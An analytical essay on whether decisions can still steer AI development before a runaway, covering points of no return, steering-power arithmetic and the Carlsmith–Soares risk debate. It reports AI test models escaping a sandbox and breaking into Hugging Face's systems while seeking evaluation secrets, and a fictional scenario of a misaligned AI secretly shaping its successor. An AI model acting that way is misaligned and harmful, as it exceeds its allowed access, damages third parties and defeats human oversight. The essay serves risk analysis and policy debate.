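# Can decisions made now still steer the outcome before runaway AGI?

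## The claim, and the situation it describes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are trying to build it. Some researchers and executives, including a few who run this work, think AI development could soon slip out of human control, and that about a year, or a small number of decisions, remains before it does. Others see a long series of chances to intervene. Fatalists think companies and countries are competing so hard that the outcome no longer depends on what anyone decides.

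These positions partly answer different questions: how many decisions remain, how much each could change, and whether anyone is able and willing to make them. Even if few decisions remain, each could change a great deal, and someone may be able and willing to make them. But in public discussion, people tend to go from "few" to "too late" without giving an argument.

### Terms

An AGI must be able to do many kinds of work well, not only write excellent code. A good candidate would be a system that a firm could use as its accountant, translator and programmer, and that did each job at least as well as a skilled person.

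Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including mathematics, law, chemistry and military command. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small forecasting nonprofit, uses the word more strictly in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, where he describes systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Elon Musk uses it more loosely. On 22 November 2026, two days after an AI-assisted proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, he announced that superintelligence had arrived, as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. The proof is a result in only one field, so his announcement was premature by the definition used here.

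Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. For example, a model might think up a new training method, run the experiments and use the results to train its successor. The process is full when no human takes part, and it can be partial for a long time before that. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading companies, but that the companies have only begun training them to do the whole research process. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that this training succeeds by the end of 2028.

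Runaway AGI means that AI capability or power grows faster than people can understand, correct or stop it. Suppose a company's AI researchers produced a new generation of models every week, while its human staff needed four weeks to test one. After twelve weeks the company would have twelve generations, and the staff would have tested three. This could happen without malice from either the people or the models. Kokotajlo compares the humans in such a company to a board of directors that oversees a workforce made up entirely of AIs and depends on the explanations they write, while everything keeps getting faster.

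A branching point is a moment when an identifiable actor can choose between options that lead to clearly different outcomes. A company deciding whether to let its models run the training of their successors without human sign-off would be at one. Real cases are often less clear. In 2026 Senator John Kennedy asked the US Senate to pass quickly, by unanimous consent, a bill meant to keep AI agents from escaping human control. Senator Rand Paul refused consent and the bill stalled, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Paul was an identifiable actor with two options, but it is much harder to say whether the law would have led to a clearly different future. Anyone counting the remaining decisions has to make that judgement repeatedly.

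### Where AI stood in early December 2026

In late 2024, most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by December 2026 the most advanced models, called frontier models, were solving complex, multi-step problems on their own and writing their own internal code. Many of them work as agents, programs that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told senators that agents can finish tasks that would take human experts days. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reported that agents work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other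 AI systems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude.

US law had changed much less. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed what AP describes as a voluntary accord with President Trump. It relies mostly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves room for regulation later. Democrats will control Congress from 2027 and want binding rules, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

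Many of that autumn's warnings refer to one event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code. OpenAI had asked for attacks within the test. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models went further because they were looking for secret information that would help them with the evaluation.

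OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that this remains the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models, and that the main driver was a highly capable research model available only to its own staff. The company first treated the incident as a security failure, then concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning that they pursued a goal in ways their developers did not intend.

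The agents were active inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. By then Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion. OpenAI, which made the agents, was therefore about six days late in noticing what they had done. This was not a runaway, because the agents were not building better AI, the intrusion ended, and people reconstructed what had happened. But a six-day delay is tolerable only while the damage agents can do in six days is limited.

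### Who says that time is short

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping develop neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. On 16 September 2026 he briefed members of Congress in private at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit (2026) quotes this answer from an NBC News report; SBS, drawing on the same report, says he gave it on the evening after the briefing. Hinton called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". He also told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that "it is going to get out of control unless we do something".

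Hinton's year is a deadline for Congress to set up safeguards, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. For that, he cited other researchers who now say "only a few years", so he puts the last useful moment for legislation well before superintelligence arrives. Retellings blurred this distinction, and Mint presented the year as the time humans have left to control AI. Hinton also gave no calculation for the twelve months in his public remarks. He pointed to forecasts that have shrunk from decades to a few years, and to AI's growing part in AI research. Both are reasons to hurry, but neither shows whether the deadline is nine months away or thirty. It seems best to treat the figure as an expert's sense of urgency. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further after the same briefing and spoke of the last few minutes in which people could keep meaningful control over such agents.

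Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published his warning on X on 22 November, two days after Alpöge's announcement. He wrote that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence on what future world ...". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang's reasoning starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did extremely well on a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his argument that, from then on, raw intelligence was not the fundamental obstacle. Models lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skill, and two years of work on those gaps brought advances in coding, cybersecurity and independent action. The Riemann proof then showed how far their intelligence had also advanced. Wang argues that AI research is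 much less demanding than that proof, so models will automate it and improve themselves. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

Wang's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a proof line by line, but showing that a new training method works or that a new model is safe usually takes experiments, which require machines and time. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. His argument gives good reason to expect that AI will be clever enough to do the research, but less reason to expect that the research will go at any particular speed.

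His sentence about the coming year is also milder than the headlines about it. Wang set no deadline, and one year of great consequence could be followed by another. But Common Dreams reported that he had warned of a "technological point of no return", and ETV Bharat said in the headline of *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that next year's choices would decide humanity's future.

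The two men were not alone. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk said they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

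The idea dates back to at least 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its final part, *V. Parting Thoughts*, puts the fate of the world in the hands of perhaps a few hundred people "at least for the next few years", after which it will be "out of our hands". The deadline does not seem to have slipped so far. "The next few years", said in 2024, and "maybe a year", said in September 2026, point to roughly the same date, although "a few" is vague enough to fit a range of dates.

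### The argument in five steps

Put as an argument, the fatalist view runs like this:

1. A runaway would come soon and move fast.
2. Few consequential decisions remain before it.
3. Options that close do not reopen.
4. Competition already determines how the remaining choices will go.
5. So decisions made now cannot steer the outcome.

This is a reconstruction from several people's claims, and none of the people quoted so far defends all five lines. Hinton, Wang and Kokotajlo come close to (1), though Kokotajlo is less sure of the date. Some critics reject (1) outright. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, says that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology, as Common Dreams reported. Aschenbrenner's few hundred people and few years are an early version of (2). The clearest example of (3) is the superintelligence that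 Wang describes as "1000x smarter" than humans. People can decide not to build such a system before it exists, but if they changed their minds afterwards, they would have to get the system to accept that.

Support for (4) comes from Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reported that he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing developers who would be less careful. If every company reasons this way, they will all continue no matter what they fear.

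Politicians also appeal to the race, but usually to make a different point. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He was arguing against one decision, and he assumed that it would make a difference. Someone who believed (5) would have no reason to care whether Congress rushed.

One can accept (1) to (3) and still deny (5). If a runaway is near, and the decisions before it are few and irreversible, each decision may matter enormously, like the last few moves of a close game. Without (4), the argument doesn't show that these decisions can't steer the outcome. The earlier premises support (4) by ruling out the time and repeated chances that might loosen the hold of competition. With decades to spare and many chances to try again, rivals might make peace or a new government might change the rules, and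 people might then be free to make choices that competition dictates today.

Most people who issue warnings deny (5), and their warnings would make little sense otherwise. Hinton qualifies his prediction with an "unless". Wang added a day later that "this path is not inevitable", and he calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as bound to come and its safety as the only open problem. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen want to stretch the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

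Their agreement is weak evidence against (5), though. People who had concluded that nothing could be done would seldom brief senators or write open appeals, so they are probably underrepresented in the public record. Insiders' probability estimates do not help either. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These estimates do not show how much any decision could change the risk, so a fatalist and an activist could both accept them.

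A company whose leaders sincerely reject (5) can still behave just as (4) predicts, so what people do is a better test than what they say about inevitability. On that test, Wang's case is mixed. He points out that Meta delayed the launch of its Muse AI for months and signed an industry safety accord, and that Mark Zuckerberg has called on all the labs, Meta included, to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. But The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that Wang does not say whether Meta's own course belongs to the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang promised no slowdown at Meta and asked for no government intervention. Fithian himself proposed that labs stop training new frontier models at once and that the halt be made international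 through negotiation with China.

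## What a point of no return is, and for whom

The argument for distinguishing a deadline like Hinton's from the arrival of superintelligence predates the alarm of 2026. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people who hope to reduce the danger should plan around the date they lose their influence, because it may come years before an AI takes over. He called that date the point of no return, after which nothing these people do can reduce the danger much.

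Kokotajlo had career advice in mind. Suppose a student expects an AI takeover in twelve years and starts a six-year doctorate. If the chance to change anything disappears after five years, the student graduates too late, even though the expected takeover is still six years away. He later added that a nuclear war or a pandemic could also end people's influence, and that a career plan has to allow for those too.

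### Losing before the takeover

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while humans still seem to be in charge. In one, a company has built an AI agent with superhuman abilities and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning make it pursue the goals people intend. Other developers will soon have similar systems, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only other unaligned systems will be strong enough to oppose them. Kokotajlo considers it too late at this stage, even if the conquest takes years. But this assumes that nobody can force the other developers to stop. A government able to shut down their data centres could still prevent the release, even though the company's own safety researchers could not.

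In another example, which requires no superhuman system, many weak, specialised AIs already work throughout the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

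The last example requires even less of AI, which only has to be good at persuasion. In this scenario, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. The factions with the most money and data have the best tools and hold everyone's attention. Kokotajlo adds a version in which the people worried about AI fall out with each other, or get worse at working out what is true.

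He found the same idea in a remark by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Ord pointed out that the effects of climate change arrive so late that the world could pass a point of no return well before the catastrophe. He advised thinking more about the period in which people can still act and less about the moment of catastrophe.

Forecasters usually publish dates for AI capabilities rather than for a point of no return. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, reported that he had moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over a leading company's programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The point of no return may not have moved a year and a half closer too, because it depends on what laws exist by then, how close the competitors are and who is paying attention, as well as on how well AI can program.

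### Does the date exist?

Zack M. Davis, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, accepted that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but argued that a point of no return is a feature of somebody's plan rather than a fact about the world. Davis gave the example of trying to stop a falling one-kilogram ball before it hits the ground. When it becomes too late depends on what there is to stop the ball with. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold X units is useless after X/9.8 seconds, which is five seconds for a 49-unit net and ten for a 98-unit net. Davis wrote that it would therefore be odd to treat the deadline as a given and use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

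Davis also doubted that real influence ends at any identifiable moment. People who are pessimistic about AI should think that most of it has already been lost. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A takeover would happen on a particular day, but on this view influence is lost gradually over a long time, so any date given for its loss is at best an approximation.

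Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He replied that he had always defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group or even one person with some influence to lose. He also meant it to be relative to the influence the group has now. A group that had far more influence five years ago hasn't necessarily passed the point, which comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". Davis was not satisfied, since gradual loss appears in the post only as a possibility to keep in mind.

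The reply implies, though neither of them spelled it out, that a group whose influence declines smoothly never reaches the point of no return, even as its influence shrinks to almost nothing. If influence halves every year and counts as mostly gone at a tenth of its starting level, that takes a little over three years from whenever the group starts counting. A group that calculated the date in 2020 would get 2023, and if it recalculated in 2023 it would get 2026. The date stays fixed only if there is something like a sudden drop in influence, for example when a system that nobody can recall is released.

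Davis is right that nobody can discover the date by studying AI alone, and Kokotajlo is right that influence can run out before the disaster. Neither settles how suddenly that influence will be lost. The deadlines in the public debate have hardly moved since 2024, which suggests that insiders expect a sudden loss but is only weak evidence that they are right.

Another commenter pointed out that there is also no point of no return if we count everything people could do in principle. Somebody could always sit down at a computer and type in the source code of a safe superintelligence, so it would never be too late. Any useful definition therefore has to specify which options count as feasible.

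### A formal version from climate research

Climate scientists had the same trouble with "too late", and they dealt with it by stating every assumption. The definition that van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) give in *On determining the point of no return in climate change* starts from a safe region, such as warming of at most 2°C in the year 2100. It adds a required probability of ending up there and a set of permitted policies. The point of no return is the first year in which even the most drastic permitted policy falls short of the required probability. Turned round, it is the end of the period in which some policy still works:

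T = the latest time t at which the maximum, over all a in A, of P(safe | a starts at t) is at least b

A is the set of policies the actor can carry out, P is the probability of a safe outcome if policy a starts at time t, and b is the lowest probability the actor will accept. If the world is on course for safety anyway, there is no deadline. Van Zalinge and colleagues found no deadline for the lowest of the four standard emission scenarios.

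Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, applied the idea with a statistical model that they fitted to a large collection of climate simulations. Their moderate policy raises the share of renewable energy by two percentage points a year, and their fast one by five. The most extreme one ends all emissions at once, which is physically possible but hard to imagine. These are the dates they calculated for the 2°C target:

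| Policy | b = 50% | b = 67% | b = 90% | b = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Zero emissions at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Two governments that agree on every fact about the climate and on the policy could still set deadlines eighteen years apart, because one accepts a 50% chance of failure and the other only 5%. Similarly, people may disagree about how much time is left to steer AI partly because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and forecasts of AI progress will not settle that disagreement.

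New options can also delay the point of no return. If the world could remove a lot of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, the moderate policy's date for a 67% chance of meeting the 2°C target would move from 2035 to 2042. Across all the policies and probabilities, the dates for that target run from 2022 to 2062. For a 90% chance of meeting the stricter 1.5°C target with the moderate policy, it was already too late when the paper came out in 2018. Adding carbon removal moved the date to 2019, so the point of no return was in the future again. A new way of checking what an AI system is really trying to do might also delay a point of no return.

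The probabilities behind these dates change smoothly. If the moderate policy starts in 2035, the chance of staying below 2°C is 67%; if it starts in 2040, the chance is 47%. Missing the deadline by five years lowers the chance by twenty percentage points, which is a serious loss but still leaves nearly even odds. Davis's slope and Kokotajlo's date are compatible here, because the model calculates the slope and the date is when the probability falls below a threshold that somebody has chosen.

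The formal date differs from Kokotajlo's in one respect. It depends on how good the best available outcome is, while his depends on how much difference the actor can make. Suppose Congress could raise the chance of a good outcome to 60% by acting well, or let it sink to 20% by acting badly. If the required chance is 90%, the deadline has passed, but Congress still has a great deal of steering power, equal to 40 percentage points. If the chance were 95% whatever Congress did, the deadline would lie ahead, but Congress would have no steering power. To support their claim that decisions can no longer steer the outcome, fatalists would have to show that the 40 points are gone, not just that 90% is out of reach.

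Climate scientists can fill in the formula using dozens of simulations built on known physics. Nobody can do the same for AI, because there is no tested model of how a given law changes the probability of losing control of it. The formula is still useful as a list of what anyone setting a deadline has to specify. Hinton named an actor (Congress) and, roughly, a policy (safeguards). He did not say how likely the safeguards would be to work if they came in time, or how much a year's delay would lower that likelihood. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the chance of success would drop sharply after his year or decline gradually.

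### Whose point it is

Different actors have different options, so they have different deadlines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, so one group can lose it while another keeps it, and a group can lose control over small things without losing it over large ones. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI lost control of a test but kept control of its business, while Hugging Face, which had no say in the test, temporarily lost control of some of its own systems. Enough disruption can make people lose control in this sense even if no AI takes over.

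The deadlines can be far apart. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leading American company will finish training a dangerous system in 24 months, and its American and Chinese rivals are a few months behind.

An employee of the company can argue against the project until the managers commit the money and computers to it, say in month 12. After that, resigning may ease the employee's conscience but probably won't change the plan. The company can cancel the training until month 24, but this gains only the few months until a rival finishes. Congress can stop all the American companies. If a law takes nine months to pass and enforce, Congress has to start by month 15. The United States and China together could stop everyone, perhaps for years. If they need 18 months to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections, they have to start by month 6.

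The agreement between governments achieves the most but has to begin first, while the company's decision achieves the least and can wait longest. Month 6 is the deadline only for the agreement. If the two governments miss it, they lose the chance of a better result, but together they can still do whatever Congress could do alone, and they have at least as much time as Congress to do it.

The delay between deciding and having an effect can matter more than anything else in the calculation. When van Zalinge and colleagues assumed that governments could directly set the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, the point of no return came around 2050. When governments could only cut emissions and had to wait for the air to respond, it came about 30 years earlier. The climate model was simplified and the researchers attached little importance to the exact years, but the size of the gap is still instructive.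 A legislature is more like the governments that could only cut emissions, because it can only write laws for the companies that control the computers.

Counting the United States and China as one actor also assumes that they can agree, and a vague deadline may make agreement harder. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, start from earlier findings about groups that must cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the threshold was, though not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference. In theory, cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. The finding may not carry over from experimental groups to rival governments. But if Hinton's year could as easily be nine months as thirty,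 each government can hope that some time is left and wait for the other to be cautious first.

### Hard and soft points

Some writers on AI risk distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from switching them off. At the soft point, people can still switch the systems off but no longer want to, because their economies, armies or even love lives depend on them. These writers tend to think the soft point will come first and that people underrate it.

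Kokotajlo's example of an economy full of profitable AI describes a soft point of no return. His example of an isolated superhuman agent is more difficult to classify. Its makers can still switch it off, but they can't switch off the agents their rivals are about to build, so the makers already face a hard point of no return.

The return of GPT-4o is thin evidence that the world has passed the soft point. OpenAI withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people were so fond of it. But this reversed an unpopular product decision, and nobody was trying to remove GPT-4o as a threat to humanity. People might behave very differently if they believed a system was dangerous.

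A better objection to soft points is that political will can return after it fades, so it seems wrong to call its loss a point of no return. There may be little will this year and plenty after an accident or a wave of job losses. The Democrats' coming control of Congress gives the objection some support, since they want the binding rules that the September accord left out.

Defenders of the idea reply that they mean something worse than a temporary drop in the will to govern. Institutions could become so dependent on AI, or on the companies that sell it, that nobody with power still has an independent will to govern. Kokotajlo's persuasion example shows how this might happen. Political will normally returns because voters learn something, argue about it and elect somebody else. If persuasion tools have ruined public argument, they have also damaged this process. Dependence on AI for accounting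 or logistics makes switching it off expensive, but people can still decide later that it is worth the expense.

The remaining dispute depends mostly on timing, because political will has to return early enough to be used before the hard point arrives. If the hard point is fifteen years away, several elections come first, and a soft point today is a setback. If it is two years away, a change of mind in year three comes too late, and the soft point was the one that mattered. The first year in which nothing feasible works is therefore a poor marker when feasibility depends on politics, because a later year may be better. Using the latest time at which something still works allows for that improvement, but nobody can be sure when that time is until afterwards.

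### A fictional case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company finds signs that Agent-4, which does much of its research, is misaligned, and must decide whether to keep using it. In an online discussion of hard and soft points of no return, a commenter used the scenario to test the definition that such a point comes when even the people in charge can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on what they find.

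In the version of the story that ends badly, the commenter put the point of no return at the moment when the company declares Agent-4 innocent. The company could still have switched Agent-4 off then, since otherwise it would have had nothing to decide. That makes this a soft point of no return, and a hard one follows once the AIs are strong enough to resist. The soft point also applies to very few people. Members of the public who have never heard of Agent-4 have no decision to make, and for them it may have been too late for months.

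The commenter added that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the point would have come earlier, with the decisions that allowed it to become misaligned unnoticed, such as spending too little computing power on checks. The same budget decision can therefore be the point of no return in one history and an ordinary mistake in another. Suppose thorough checks would catch a misaligned Agent-4 nine times in ten and limited checks five times in ten, and that the company can always contain the system once it knows. Choosing the limited checks lowers the chance of safety from 90% to 50%. The managers who set the budget can't know whether those checks will catch Agent-4. If they do, the chance of safety goes back up, and the company's verdict becomes the last decision that matters. If they don't, the company never reaches a verdict, and the budget was the last decision that mattered.

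The scenario's more hopeful ending has the same problem. In it, the company slows down and builds safer models, including Safer-3, which helps design Safer-4. The scenario's creators say this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. The commenter pointed out that if Safer-3 were secretly misaligned and designed Safer-4 to serve its own aims, that would be the point of no return. To people at the company, the day Safer-3 handed over its design would look like any other successful day of work. Similarly, Aengenheyster and colleagues expected that scientists would probably recognise the crossing of a climate threshold only in hindsight, and they took this as a reason to choose more cautious policies.

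## Whether few remaining decisions mean little influence

In the earlier example, Congress had 40 points of steering power. Those points might depend on one vote or on fifty, and Congress could also hold fifty votes that change nothing. The number of votes therefore does not show how much Congress can steer the outcome.

### Measuring steering power

An actor's steering power is the gap between the best and the worst that the actor can bring about:

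steering power = P(good outcome | best available choice) − P(good outcome | worst available choice)

If the actor has several decisions to make, a "choice" here is a plan covering all of them.

Suppose a company's only remaining decision is whether to release an AI system that nobody could recall. If the chance of a good outcome is 30% with the release and 80% without it, that decision gives the company 50 percentage points of steering power. Now suppose the release is certain, and the company has a hundred decisions left about the system's name, price and launch dates. If the chance of a good outcome stays at 30% whatever the company picks, its steering power is zero.

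The measure can mislead because it includes the power to do damage. An engineer who could leak the unreleased system onto the internet also has about 50 points. But if the chance of a good outcome is 80% when the engineer just does the job, and 81% when the engineer does everything possible for safety, only one of those points is an improvement. People who ask for safeguards, as Hinton does, care about the gain over what would happen anyway, and that gain can be tiny even for an actor with a lot of steering power.

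The measure also doesn't depend on whether the actor can tell which choice is best. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole human future but has no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment pivotal and reserves "influential" for moments when people know enough to use their opportunities.

### How chances combine

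The numbers in this example are invented to show how much depends on the way chances combine. Suppose people get n chances to prevent a runaway, each has a 20% probability of success, and one success is enough. If the chances are independent, so that failure at one does not make failure at the next more likely, the probability of preventing a runaway is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 49% for three chances and 89% for ten.

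The total is lower if the chances share a cause of failure. If there is no political will half the time, every chance fails in those cases, and the other half work as before. Ten chances then give a total of only 45%, and even a thousand would not raise it above 50%, because extra chances don't help without political will.

In other situations every step has to go right, as when a rocket has ten parts and the failure of any one destroys it. If each part works 90% of the time, all ten work only 35% of the time.

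| Assumption | 1 decision | 3 decisions | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough, 20% each, independent | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| The same, but a shared cause blocks everything half the time | 10% | 24% | 45% |
| Every step must succeed, 90% each, independent | 90% | 73% | 35% |

The number of chances left matters less than whether they are independent and whether people need one success or all of them. If every step must succeed, having only a few left is an advantage.

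The same arithmetic shows how much each decision matters. When one success is enough, wasting one of ten chances lowers the probability of success from 89% to 87%. Wasting one of three lowers it from 49% to 36%, and wasting the only one lowers it from 20% to zero. As chances run out, the outlook gets worse, but more depends on each chance that remains. The fatalist is right about the outlook, but it doesn't follow that decisions no longer matter.

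When decisions depend on a shared cause, one that changes that cause can also matter more than all the others. If an election reliably restored political will, it would raise the total probability of success across ten chances from 45% to 89%, though people might not count the election as a decision about AI.

I think the table's least realistic assumption is that the chances are independent, because the same few governments and companies would have to act on most of them. Senator Paul blocked the bill on AI agents, which is also some evidence about how the next bill will fare, since many of the same senators will vote on it. Competition between companies could also spoil many chances at once.

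### The dispute over multiplying stages

Researchers have argued for years about how to calculate AI risk. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that divided the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10%.

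A shorter version of his argument has three steps. First, by 2070 people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works. Second, systems of this kind that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Third, people deploy systems that do seek power in unintended ways, and those systems disempower humanity.

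Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave these three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Much of the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's came from real disagreements, for example about how suddenly AI abilities will improve. But Soares also blamed the method, accusing Carlsmith of what MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the multiple stage fallacy.

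People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near one half. The product of n steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. In the standard example, from 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about even odds and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

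There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. It is always true that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

People find it hard to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened. If Trump had survived the first three stages, he was probably a much better campaigner than Silver had assumed, so Silver should have given the later stages high probabilities. People also mistakenly include steps that the outcome doesn't require.

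Soares showed how the method could produce the opposite bias. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work competently. Someone might give these three conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. None of these looks extreme, but multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own estimates.

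Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three. People might get through with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some claims have many separate parts, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery. An argument should be divided into as many parts as it actually has, and for AI he considered three parts close to the minimum. But he agreed that he should look harder for causes that could make several steps happen together, such as a fast takeoff or general incompetence.

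I think Carlsmith is right about Soares's three conditions and Soares is right about the habit of choosing moderate numbers. Their dispute also shows why the remaining chances are so hard to count. One person might list six steps that must all happen before a catastrophe and see six chances to prevent it, any one of which would be enough. Another might describe the same future as three conditions that must all hold for survival, which gives three ways to fail and makes it seem that hardly any chances remain.

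The historical evidence is mixed on whether the remaining chances to steer the outcome would be missed for a common reason. Soares describes the coronavirus pandemic as a warning that cost ten trillion dollars, yet the world still failed to end gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. He expects governments to waste warnings about AI in the same way. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If Soares is right, one wasted warning is a reason to expect that the next will be wasted too.

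### A first try that has to succeed

Yudkowsky has a different reason for doubting that many chances help. He argued in 2022 that the first AI people run that is intelligent enough to kill everyone has to be safe, because if it isn't, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He thinks humanity would work out how to make such an AI safe within a hundred years if it had unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that researchers can learn something beforehand by studying weaker systems, but then have to apply the lessons to a system that differs in the most important respect, since it could win. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, a test that a clever thief would pass by returning the ten dollars.

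His examples come from engineering and war. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA could still send as many corrections as it wanted, but the lander could not receive them because they all depended on that one antenna.

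The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built before the Second World War, shows that many decisions can amount to a single try. French planners built the forts, reformed the army and prepared to send troops where needed. They expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, leaving time to respond. The Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. France could have lost many skirmishes and learned from them, but it could not go back to 1929 and build the line again.

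These cases show that a project can have only one try even if it consists of many small steps, some of them repeatable. They don't show how likely a first try with dangerous AI is to fail. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out, the real dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and we can't estimate that from historical analogies.

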